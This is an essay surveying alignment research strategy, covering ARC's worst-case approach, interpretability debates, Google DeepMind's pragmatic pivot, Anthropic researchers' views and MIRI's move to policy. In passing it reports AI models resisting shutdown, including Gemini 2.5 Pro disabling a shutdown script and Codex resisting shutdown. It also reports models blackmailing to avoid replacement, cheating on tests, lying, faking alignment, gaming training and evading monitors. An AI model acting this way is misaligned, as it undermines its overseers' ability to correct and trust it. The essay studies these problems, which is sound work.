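One way to repair the method is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they would have missed. But the AI may have learned about events the cameras never show, such as what code is running on a computer, through a process too large to break into pieces the assistants could handle. In that case the raters still cannot detect the tampering.

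The next repair is to search only for models of the world that people can understand. As a counterexample, Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything at the level of atoms and never has to connect atoms to the things people care about. Such an AI turned out to be impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But an AI might still reason at a higher level in terms alien to people, so he went back to improving the method.

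Christiano sees several advantages in working this way. It is often quicker to think of one failure than to learn how an algorithm behaves in practice, and researchers can use toy cases, since a method for the worst case has to work in those too. They also do not need to know what future AI will look like. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and thought a failed search would probably identify some hard cases that explain why alignment is difficult.

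In the example, the worst-case test raises r, the chance that a finished method holds up and developers use it, at the expense of D, because it rejects methods that would have worked in the real world but fail in an imaginable one. Passing the test still doesn't prove a method safe. Christiano expected at best some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a flaw, after which experiments could still reveal one. He wanted theoretical and applied work to go on in parallel, because he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

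By 2026 Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of AI systems without the systems taking over. One reason is that the main approaches could fail together. If very capable models learn to game their training however developers arrange it, all the research on shaping what models learn from training would fail. Monitoring would fail if people could not recognize malicious behaviour even when it was pointed out to them. Better detection might confirm a problem without providing a way to fix it.

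ARC instead aims to find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves during training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and train on those predictions. Christiano gives this about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Overall, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

In the example's terms, his 20–30% is close to q_H, and his 10% covers D and F together. With the middle of the range, the product is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, much more than the 0.004 by which he expects ARC to reduce the risk. But the 10% is ARC's chance of success, not how much its work adds to the chance that somebody succeeds. People might also avoid a takeover in some of these worlds by other means, such as agreeing not to build systems they cannot control.

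Christiano argues against waiting until existing methods fail before looking for new ones. He expects that this would leave months or years, not decades, and that people would spend much of that time on emergencies, with help from AI systems whose conceptual work might be hard to check. He also doubts that the failures would teach researchers much, because he thinks a model that hacks a company to get reward could become one that tries to take over a government just by becoming more capable, without any conceptual change. His argument therefore does not depend on Wentworth's comparison with gliders. He expects AI to change less between now and broadly superhuman systems than it did in the last ten years, which makes him more confident that researchers can prepare in advance.

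Christiano also gives one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle be enough, but that developers will not implement them well enough to prevent a takeover. In that world, improving usable methods is more important than work like ARC's. One reader objected that no alignment technique now in use has a chance of scaling much further. Anyone who agrees should give the hard world a much higher probability than Christiano does.

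### Is full understanding attainable?

One commenter on Gao's essay thinks full understanding, the central goal of ambitious interpretability, is out of reach. Full understanding might mean that a person could answer any question about an AI without delegating the work to another system. The commenter argues that AI systems inherit much of the world's detail, and no human can hold it all. Unlimited time for each question wouldn't help, because the person would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer.

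That leaves the weaker aim of finding answers that are not certain but are much more reliable than those pragmatic methods can provide. The commenter is less optimistic about this than before and mentions self-repair as one practical obstacle. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda report that when they switched off single attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text, later parts of the network partly made up for the loss. This compensation varied a great deal between prompts and was sometimes too large. Researchers often switch off a component to find out what it does, and self-repair makes the results hard to interpret. The commenter also asks why anyone who accepts this weaker aim should still call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

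Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible", but thinks "the point of doing research is to make big bets with big payoffs". The goal is vague, but Gao argues that researchers can make progress without a watertight definition, just as research on capabilities has advanced very quickly without a precise definition of artificial general intelligence. The strongest tests are still out of reach, but researchers can work towards passing slightly stronger ones. Gao admits that the incentives for this are poor, since a result that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older one, and wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

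The tests measure progress, but they do not show that a perfect score is possible. Gao's argument is strongest if partial understanding is also useful, in which case the dispute is mainly about what to call the work. The commenter still wants most of the ambitious agendas to continue, and thinks many of them are more likely than pragmatic ones to apply to very different future systems.

ARC avoids part of the objection by dropping the requirement that humans understand the explanation. Christiano hopes that computers will find explanations by the same kind of search that trains networks. When a reader asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like, he described a large mathematical object from which nobody could learn the rules of chess. But it should predict how often the program wins from a given position with less computation than playing out the games. In games where the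 program was not trying, the estimated chance of winning would drop, though the explanation would never give the reason. Similarly, developers could use an explanation to estimate how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should jump if the model had started a takeover attempt. Christiano acknowledges that this would not work directly for a takeover that an investigation would also miss.

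Another defence of ambitious research is that nobody can know its uses beforehand. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) challenged the usual accounts of how interpretability would reduce risk, and Richard Ngo replied that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine in advance. This is a good reason not to reject research just because nobody can describe its benefits yet. But it applies equally to every ambitious programme, so it can't help a funder choose between Wentworth's, Gao's and Christiano's.

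A reader of Christiano's essay raised another difficulty, which would remain even if ARC could explain any network. Whether an action serves someone's intentions depends partly on what they meant, what they were mistaken about and who else is affected, and the model does not contain all of these facts. An explanation can help predict an outcome, but someone still has to specify which outcomes are bad. Wentworth and Lorell's work on abstraction might eventually help with part of this problem by providing a precise way to refer to the things people care about.

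## The case for improving methods that already work

People who would rather improve usable methods often agree that these methods may eventually stop working. They argue that extra researchers will still achieve more by improving these methods, because researchers can test their ideas on real models and the results will be available if powerful AI arrives early. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, made a detailed case of this kind in December 2025, when it explained why it no longer tries to reverse-engineer networks completely.

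Neel Nanda leads the team. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, says Nanda's view of the field's prospects changed from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". The invented example offers a similar choice between a large but uncertain gain from principled work and a small but more likely gain from usable work.

### Why one team gave up on full understanding

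Google DeepMind's researchers found that ambitious work, their own and other people's, had made less progress than they had hoped, and several obstacles looked likely to last. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap, sometimes across several layers. Current models also reach many of their answers by writing long chains of reasoning and calling other programs, so an explanation of one pass through the network covers only one step of the process. Sparse autoencoders had also left errors that showed no sign of going away.

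The team noticed that networks seem to contain some clear structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers had made progress on the clear structure and very little on the rest. The team is willing to ignore the messy part, or to put limits on how much it matters, and see how much they can achieve with the clear part. The plan could fail if a dangerous behaviour depended mostly on the messy part.

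Meanwhile, models had become more useful to study. Researchers had theorized for years about models recognizing when they are being tested, but before 2025 they had seen only minor signs of it. They can now study this behaviour in leading models, along with cheating on tasks and pretending to be aligned.

The team's main regret is how it used to measure progress. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. The team had spent those months improving a score for how well its tools could reconstruct a model's activations, without knowing how much a slightly better score mattered.

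The team does not want ambitious work to stop. It calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and accepts that the approach might succeed with more time and investment. It claims only that the next researcher to enter the field will probably do more good by taking the pragmatic route. More controversially, it wants to judge ambitious work as it judges everything else, by whether the results help with real tasks. Under that standard, an explanation that passed one of Gao's stricter tests would count for little until it helped with a real task.

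### North Stars and proxy tasks

The team's alternative starts from the real goal, which is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well. Researchers pick a *North Star*, an intermediate goal that would bring the real one closer, such as stopping models from behaving differently when people test them. Nobody can work on future models yet, so researchers choose a proxy task on a current one. To decide whether a proxy is good enough, they ask whether success on it would convince them that they had come closer to the North Star.

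One project began with the problem that training data can contain a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. For example, a very capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to respond to them. The long-term goal was to control what a model learns in such cases. As a proxy task, the researchers tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. Several ideas failed, but removing the part of the model's activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept worked.

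A proxy task can also test how well researchers understand a model. The team studied a case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems one at a time and learned that it would be shut down before it finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was only confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, rather than trying to protect itself, as its behaviour might suggest. The researchers predicted that stating the priority clearly would solve the problem, and when they did so, the model always complied.

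The researchers never had to look inside the model, which is typical of the approach. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first and building new ones only when those fail. However, the explanation that fitted Gemini did not cover every model. Palisade Research, another group, later found that some versions of OpenAI's coding model Codex occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The first team could only speculate about the reason because it had no access to OpenAI's models.

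Researchers may also follow their curiosity without a proxy task, but only for a limited time. The team aims for two weeks, after which researchers need objective evidence that their findings are real, such as a correct prediction about what a change to the model will do. If they have none, they can extend the deadline once, and should then move on to another approach or problem.

### A plan that could be used at any time

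The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, with extra weight on the next two to five. It argues that the ten-year goal makes sense even if AGI is 20 years away, because long-term progress would still consist of shorter steps, and researchers move faster when they get feedback at each one. The extra weight on the next two to five years does depend on timelines. The team thinks AGI could plausibly arrive in that window, that those cases are the most important to influence, and that today's models are better stand-ins for systems that will arrive soon.

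Google DeepMind had already made the possible early arrival of highly capable AI central to its wider safety plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how the company intends to prevent severe harm from systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. According to the paper, some approaches could offer more robust theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, while others are more improvised but ready sooner. Shah, Irpan and colleagues are very uncertain about when such systems will arrive, but think it plausible that they will by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, with measures that developers could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary.

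In practice, this means methods that fit into the way companies already build models. One is amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. For example, two copies of a model could each try to point out flaws in the other's answers, so that a human judge learns of errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. The plan adds a second line of defence in case training still produces a misaligned model. Developers do not fully trust the model, so they limit what it can access and use. They also run automatic checks on its outputs that need few resources, and pass suspicious cases to checks that need more.

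The invented example shows why an anytime approach is attractive. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be early or late, and a principled line of work that would eventually succeed has a 5% chance of finishing before the early deadline and a 50% chance before the late one. F then averages 0.275, almost exactly the break-even point, so the two kinds of work seem equally good. But if the deadline is early, principled work is worth only 0.015 × 0.05 = 0.00075, less than a fifth of the 0.004 for usable work. If it is late, principled work is worth 0.0075, nearly twice as much as usable work. Anyone who gives the early case more weight than its probability, as the interpretability team does, should choose usable work. The extra weight is easiest to justify if work on current models helps more when the deadline is near, which in the example means that u is higher in the early case.

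An anytime method also has to work on the systems that exist when the deadline comes. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity": capabilities will not jump suddenly as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress might still be very fast in calendar time, because AI could speed up the research. If the assumption is right, a method only has to work for the next few increases in capability, not for arbitrarily capable systems. Meanwhile, researchers can watch for faults and prepare for what comes after.

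Wentworth's comparison with gliders and rockets assumes nearly the opposite. The continuous view seems to be gaining ground. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that fewer people now think researchers must get alignment right on the first attempt, though some still fear there will be too little time to iterate. It quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks the problem has turned out more manageable than people feared because researchers can repeatedly get it wrong, recover and learn. He argues that new models need so much capital that no single one will give its owner a decisive advantage. But his reasoning addresses only the fear of one catastrophic leap. Iteration would still fail if a model hid its faults through many gradual steps, because nobody would know there was anything to fix.

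Shah and colleagues consider what would happen if they were wrong about how AI will develop. If the current way of building AI stopped producing progress, much of their research would matter less, but the danger would also be smaller. If something quite different replaced it, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and would need rethinking from the start.

They call anytime methods the right focus for the main safety plan of a company that builds frontier AI, but add that slower research that might make AI safer is also worth funding, including formal methods and the theory of agents. The argument for anytime methods is strongest for people who may have to make a particular model safe next year, and much weaker for a mathematician with no access to frontier models.

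### Aligning a researcher instead of a superintelligence

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues for a lower target in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). People need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, but they do not have to align a superintelligence themselves. This should be much easier, because human researchers could read and understand the model's work. Leike reasons that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, a model at their level could too. This target is the looser of Martin's two standards of robustness.

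Leike was nervous in early 2025. Developers had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which some researchers feared would teach models to deceive people in pursuit of their own goals. Among the new models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Leike wrote an internal memo about the problem, but he says later events did not bear out his concerns.

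Over the next six months, scores on automated audits improved a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did much better than Anthropic's May models, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Leike was most encouraged by how simple the remedies were. To reduce agentic misalignment, which includes blackmail, his colleagues made some extra training examples, new situations for reinforcement learning and artificial data for the reward model. The rate fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards and was still at that level when he wrote in January 2026.

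Sonnet 4.5's 0% on Anthropic's alignment tests turned out to be misleading, so its scores alone are weak evidence. Opus 4.5 is better evidence. Anthropic found and removed training data that was making the model much more aware of being tested. The final model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned, which you would not expect if it had only learned to recognize them. Leike thinks test awareness affected the scores somewhat, but that most of the improvement was real. He calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

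The ease of these fixes is only partly good news. Leike notes that it would also be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. And if simple fixes work, companies have strong reasons to apply them anyway. Wentworth could accept all of Leike's evidence and still argue that iteration would have solved these problems by default. Leike answers that somebody has to do the work, since knowing how to solve a problem does not solve it.

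Leike's main concession is about tasks that are hard to grade. Like Hubinger, he thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can check what models produce. Once they cannot, improving models will be like chasing a higher score on a test you cannot see and do not fully trust. Anthropic spent much of 2025 on ways to supervise models on such tasks and made little progress. Leike's best guess is that his team had reliable answers only for tasks where extra reasoning did not help, so the techniques had nothing to improve.

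Leike does not think this rules out an automated researcher, because some alignment research has measurable results and because models could try many ideas and let people sort through the findings. But in April 2026 he wrote that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes judgement to evaluate. Later work supports both points. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that AI researchers reduced ten measurable kinds of misbehaviour and did better than 28 experienced people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that on tasks without clear criteria, AI researchers could unintentionally produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments.

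According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. On its *Alignment* page in October 2026, Anthropic announced a report on unintended actions that its researchers had seen Claude take, some during the company's own use of the model. Other kinds of misbehaviour can appear even after one has been removed.

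### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim for it. A proxy task tracks the real goal only in the conditions researchers had in mind when they chose it. If they keep selecting whatever scores best, they will eventually select methods that exploit differences between the proxy and the goal. The interpretability team accepts this and tells researchers to keep asking how a high score could mislead them, to test their methods on different data, and to change the proxy when it no longer tracks the North Star.

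Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the pivot but thinks this advice leaves out the hardest part, which is knowing when a proxy has stopped tracking its goal. Researchers use a proxy because they cannot measure the goal directly, so they have nothing reliable to compare it with. With Sonnet 4.5, the misalignment rate's sudden drop to exactly zero warned them. If the rate had fallen a little with each new model, the same fault might have looked like steady progress.

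The problem gets worse the harder people optimise for the proxy. A team that tries five methods and keeps the best has had little chance to exploit the proxy's quirks. Training a model directly on the score optimises for it much harder, and can teach the model to evade detection. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to avoid using their monitors as a training signal. This reduces Amer's problem but does not solve it.

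Choosing the right model to test on can also help. In a "prefill attack", researchers write the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. The team found this surprisingly effective for getting models to reveal secrets. A reader of its post said it may work only because current models don't check for it, and expected it to work less well on smarter ones. The reader suggested testing the method on a model that researchers have taught about prefill attacks. One of the post's writers agreed that this makes sense for testing one specific thing, but preferred to use real models when they already show the problem, because artificial ones have their own quirks. A method that passed both tests would be more trustworthy than a method that passed only one.

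The team also accepts that some problems have no good proxy yet. It thinks detecting deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words will be extremely important, but it would usually wait to work on this because it is so unsure what those models will look like. Waiting is reasonable if capabilities grow gradually and somebody is ready to start once a useful proxy exists, but it is much riskier if the first dangerous model arrives soon after that proxy.

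*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a different complaint, about what happens to research that aims at understanding. Its writer, Yogesh, distinguishes learning something true about how a model works from improving a chosen result, such as by reducing deception. Looking inside a model takes a lot of resources, and if researchers who do it have to beat methods that need fewer, projects will survive based on whether they improve the chosen result. People might then abandon a line of work that was teaching them something, without counting that as a loss.

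The team replies that researchers can score understanding too. They can test a claim about a model by making a prediction that would probably fail if the claim were false, as in the shutdown case, and the team would welcome any complicated method that demonstrably works. This is a good answer for claims about one behaviour, but it is less convincing for the general theories the principled side hopes to find, which do not yet predict anything people want to know. Still, Yogesh describes an incentive without showing that it has stopped valuable work. The team has an example to support its side, since it thinks it lost months by judging its work by reconstruction scores.

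### Discoveries that nobody could have planned

A more ambitious objection is that important discoveries often have no foreseeable use. Richard Ngo, commenting on Google DeepMind's post, asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He fears that researchers will turn away from deep questions if they are asked how their work will help.

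The interpretability researcher David Bau made a similar argument at a workshop soon after the pivot. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, who by 1600 were making spectacles that let people keep reading and working for much longer. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. The next year, Galileo built his own, improved its magnification from three times to twenty, and showed the Venetian Senate how to use it to spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical purpose, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

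The Galileo story is less one-sided than it seems, because he could look at Jupiter only after craftsmen had spent generations improving lenses for paying customers. One reader also objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long wrestled with the big questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the text. Bau's goals also differ from the team's. He wants to know what thinking is, and would pursue the question even without a practical reason. The team says its North Stars matter less to people with such goals, though they should still test their ideas against something objective.

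Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic is a better test of the team's approach, because it shares the team's aims but not its rules. One project Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. They thought of practical tests, such as whether strengthening this direction would make the model harder to manipulate, only after finding it. The team admits that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started by looking for proxy tasks. It attributes the group's success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover, and does not expect most researchers to have either. That may be true, but it means the two-week rule guards against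 poor judgement and is not a general truth about how discoveries happen.

The team's members disagree about how much to value undirected research, but they agree that some of the field should do it. They want less of it than there is now because they think many researchers choose it for its intellectual appeal and then persist too long with ideas that are not working. They describe the two-week limit as a point for deciding consciously whether to continue, and say that researchers can keep returning to a hard problem with new approaches. Fields with slower experiments should allow more time.

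### Do small improvements change the odds?

Ngo and Rohin Shah, first author on the paper setting out Google DeepMind's safety approach, went on to argue about whether small improvements add up. Shah thinks the vast majority of progress in the world comes from them. He lists amplified oversight and monitoring models' written reasoning among the methods that could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, though people might not know beforehand that they would. Ngo wants methods based on an understanding deep enough to show in advance that they will work. Without that, he thinks, success depends on luck, and engineering work can easily do harm. Shah accepts that any such work might backfire but expects it to reduce the risk substantially overall.

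Shah supports this with an argument about probabilities. He believes that in complicated situations, the chance of success often follows a logistic curve, rising slowly at first as effort increases, then steeply, then slowly again. If p is the chance of success, the slope of the curve is proportional to p × (1 − p). This product peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5, and is still 0.21 when p is 0.7. So anyone who thinks the outcome is uncertain should expect many different kinds of work to improve the odds.

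Ngo had put the chance of catastrophe below 50% but did not trust small improvements to help. Shah found this combination strange, but described a case where it would make sense. Suppose there is a 70% chance that things will almost certainly go well whatever people do, and a 30% chance that they will almost certainly go badly. The overall chance of success is still about 70%. But if p is really either 0.99 or 0.01, the product p(1 − p) is about 0.01 in both cases, and the same small improvement adds only about a twentieth as much as it would at 0.7. An overall estimate of the risk is therefore not enough to work out the value of usable work. In the invented example, that value depends on q_M, the chance that the world is one where better usable methods would change the outcome, and two people who agree about the overall risk can disagree completely about q_M.

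## Two other answers: fund both, or buy time first

Someone who is unsure how large q_M is may prefer not to choose. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that people should push present methods as far as they will go and also start on the hard parts of alignment now. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that spent most of its history on technical alignment research, now doubts that either kind of research will be ready in time. It puts most of its effort into persuading governments to delay more powerful AI.

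### Why not leave the hard parts to AI systems?

Hubinger uses "the hard parts" to mean overseeing systems whose work is too complicated for people to check, and making sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. He supports the plan to use AI systems for this work, but gives four reasons why people should work on it themselves as well.

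He expects AI systems to take over alignment research gradually. When the hard problems arrive, the research will probably still need a lot of human work, and it will go badly if nobody has prepared.

Developers also have to align the AI researcher itself, which might require solving some of the problems they hoped to hand over to it. Whether it does depends on whether models become good at research before they become good at hiding their faults. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, suggests starting with research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, and using a huge amount of it to help automate the rest safely. One reader suspected that research on making AI more capable is inherently easier to automate than alignment research, because its results show up in measures such as revenue and developers can recover from a failure and try again,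 whereas alignment researchers depend on human judgement that may be faulty. If the reader is right, the hard problems could arrive before AI systems are much help with them.

A team that has never worked on the hard parts would not know what it was automating. It could not test the AI researcher on the team's own projects or give it feedback. Wentworth has much the same worry about clients who don't understand their problem well enough to hire an expert. Of Hubinger's four points, this seems the hardest to answer, because it holds even if the AI researchers turn out to be fast and honest.

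The last reason is that an AI researcher might need a long time to solve these problems, and a developer in a race might not have it. How much time a human head start would save depends on the problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that AI researchers already do better than experienced people at reducing measurable kinds of misbehaviour, so years of human work on similar problems might save only weeks later. Where nobody can yet measure success, early human work should save much more.

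### What Hubinger would work on

Hubinger lists nine lines of research, and several of them would improve methods that developers already have. *Control* means making it as hard as possible for a misaligned model to sabotage alignment research, so that developers can get useful work out of it for longer. Hubinger also wants better forms of scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls amplified oversight. These would have to keep improving without correct answers from humans, because humans will not have them. Another aim is to speed up the automation of alignment research.

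Character training is another such method. Developers describe the character they want a model to have and train the model towards it, and Hubinger wants that character to be stable enough to withstand other pressures in training. He bases part of his hope on an experiment in which researchers trained a model on invented documents about AI systems that exploit the preferences of reward models, then trained it to show some of the bad habits the documents described. The model picked up the other habits without being trained to show them. If good character works the same way, developers could train the traits they can check, and the model would pick up some of the others.

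Researchers can test all of this on model organisms, which are AI models deliberately built with a fault. They are named after the fruit flies and other convenient species that biologists study. Because the fault is known, researchers know how to measure whether a remedy has worked. According to Transformer, they also use these models to learn how easily misalignment appears. Hubinger next wants to study training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit. Such tasks reward a model for gathering resources and influence, and he fears that enough of this training would produce a model with long-term goals of its own. The model would then have a reason to fake good behaviour until its developers released it. He thinks developers have not yet done much of this training, but that researchers can probably start to study its effects with model organisms.

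Two other lines of research are closer to principled methods. The first, which Hubinger calls generalization science, would let researchers predict from a model's training how it will behave in untested situations. One tool for this, influence functions, estimates which training data led to which behaviour. The second, "one-shotting" alignment, would use such predictions to design a training process that developers could trust even when they can't tell whether the resulting model is aligned. The need for this kind of advance knowledge is at level 8 on Martin's scale, in the hard world.

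Interpretability could go on either side. Hubinger points out that a more capable model can get better at acting well in a test, but that it is less clear it can get better at not thinking about the test. Reading a model's thoughts may therefore still work as a check when watching its behaviour no longer does. He would use interpretability to monitor models during training and to try out remedies, which is pragmatic work, although he never says how much understanding this will take. Introspective honesty, which means training models to report their real intentions and knowledge, is also hard to place. Developers can train for it today, but they would need an independent way to know a model's intentions to be sure that the training had worked.

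All nine lines rely on experiments with real models, and none resembles Wentworth and Lorell's theory of abstraction. Wentworth could reasonably say that most of what he means by principled work is missing from Hubinger's "both". Hubinger is better read as asking for work on easy and hard problems together, with roughly the same tools.

### A split still needs a ratio

Hubinger does not say how much effort each line should get. A company with hundreds of researchers can start all nine and adjust later, but a funder with one block of effort has to decide how to divide it. In the invented example as it stands, splitting the block is never the best choice. The second half adds as much as the first in either kind of work, so whichever kind is worth more should get the whole block.

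A split makes sense if the first part of the effort in each field adds more than the rest. Suppose that the gain grows with the square root of the effort, so that half the block brings about 71% of the full gain. The results then depend on F, the chance of finishing in time:

| F | All to usable work | All to principled work | Even split | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0040 | 0.0075 | 0.0081 | 0.0085 (22% to usable work) |
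| 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0015 | 0.0039 | 0.0043 (88% to usable work) |

The best ratio varies enormously with F, so "fund both" is much less informative than it seems. But an even split comes within about a tenth of the best result in both rows, while putting everything into the wrong field loses more than half of that result. An even split is therefore sensible for someone who has no idea what F is.

The opposite happens if research has a minimum useful size. Suppose half a block of principled work achieves nothing, because the group is too small to cover the skills it needs or has to stop before it produces results. The even split is then worth only 0.0028, less than putting everything into usable work. Small funders are most at risk. A field can do both kinds of work even if each person and each small grant supports only one, so Hubinger's advice makes more sense as a description of what the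 field should contain than as a rule for dividing a single budget.

In September 2026 Hubinger replied publicly to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes Hubinger as saying that Coxon was right about the danger and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to have one, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. Ten months is too short to judge a research strategy, but his reply makes it more urgent to ask whether any strategy will have time to work.

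### How MIRI moved from theory to policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, almost the opposite of its present aim. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to see that assumption as completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. In 2017 it moved to new projects that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that this effort had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

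Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recounts most of this history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024. He judged it very unlikely that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI had changed its strategy because of two developments in 2023. First, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which made it more plausible that developers could reach dangerous AI with few new ideas. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence in nine years. Second, the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected.

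MIRI therefore put policy and communication ahead of research. Its main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project later. Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

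MIRI has not softened its view since. In December 2024 it told supporters that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". A year later it described two main teams, for communication and governance (MIRI, 2025). It projected spending about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, mostly into governance. It still funds what it calls "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". In October 2026 Soares said there was a better than even chance that humanity does not have ten years left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

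### What a later deadline is worth

The terms of the bet show why someone with these beliefs would leave research. Let q_H, the chance of the hard world, be 0.9, let q_M, the chance of the middle world, be 0.02, and let F be 0.02. These numbers are also invented, to represent a view like MIRI's. Usable work is worth only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, because the middle world is so unlikely. Principled work is worth more, at 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0009, but this is still very little because it almost never finishes in time.

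Effort spent on delay works differently, because a later deadline would help everyone who is working on a principled method, and not just one research group. Its value is roughly

value of buying time = t × q_H × S × r × (F after the delay − F now)

Here t is how much the block of effort raises the chance of a long halt, and S is the chance that all the world's principled work together would succeed given unlimited time. Suppose S is 0.5 and a halt would raise F from 0.02 to 0.5. A certain halt would then be worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.108. To beat principled work, the block would have to raise the chance of a halt by only 0.8 percentage points.

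With q_H at 0.3 and q_M at 0.4, as in the first section, the same halt is worth 0.036 and usable work is worth 0.004. The block would then have to raise the chance of a halt by 11 percentage points, which is a lot for one group's budget. The formula leaves out the extra time that a halt would give to usable work, so the threshold is somewhat lower. Even so, the case for MIRI's choice depends heavily on its pessimism about research. One defender of the strategy, answering readers of the 2024 update, wrote that without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, "I'd indeed be much less gung-ho about government intervention".

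Another reader disputed that premise, estimating that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop an original approach to alignment and that many of them shared the same background ideas. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed that absolute rest existed, and then special relativity arrived suddenly. The reader thought alignment could similarly look hopeless until somebody finds the right concepts, and wanted more people to develop their own approaches. The small number of attempts does weaken MIRI's inference from its own failure to the failure of the whole field. The historical cases are weaker evidence, since a list of famous breakthroughs leaves out the problems that never had one.

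### When a delay would be wasted

The formula multiplies t by S, so a delay is worth nothing in the hard world if nobody uses it. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why an organization that wanted a pause would not also sponsor research on the problems the pause would give people time to solve. The reply was that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research. If every funder did as MIRI has done, S would fall and the delay would lose most of its value.

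Soares and Yudkowsky have another answer, which Bourgon gives in a footnote. They think people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. Humanity should first find ways to make people smarter, for example by uploading (running a human mind on a computer), and leave alignment to those smarter people. On this view, S is the chance that such a programme works and that the smarter people then solve alignment. But the halt would have to last until a technology that does not exist yet is developed, so this plan has the usual weakness of a principled method as well as political difficulties.

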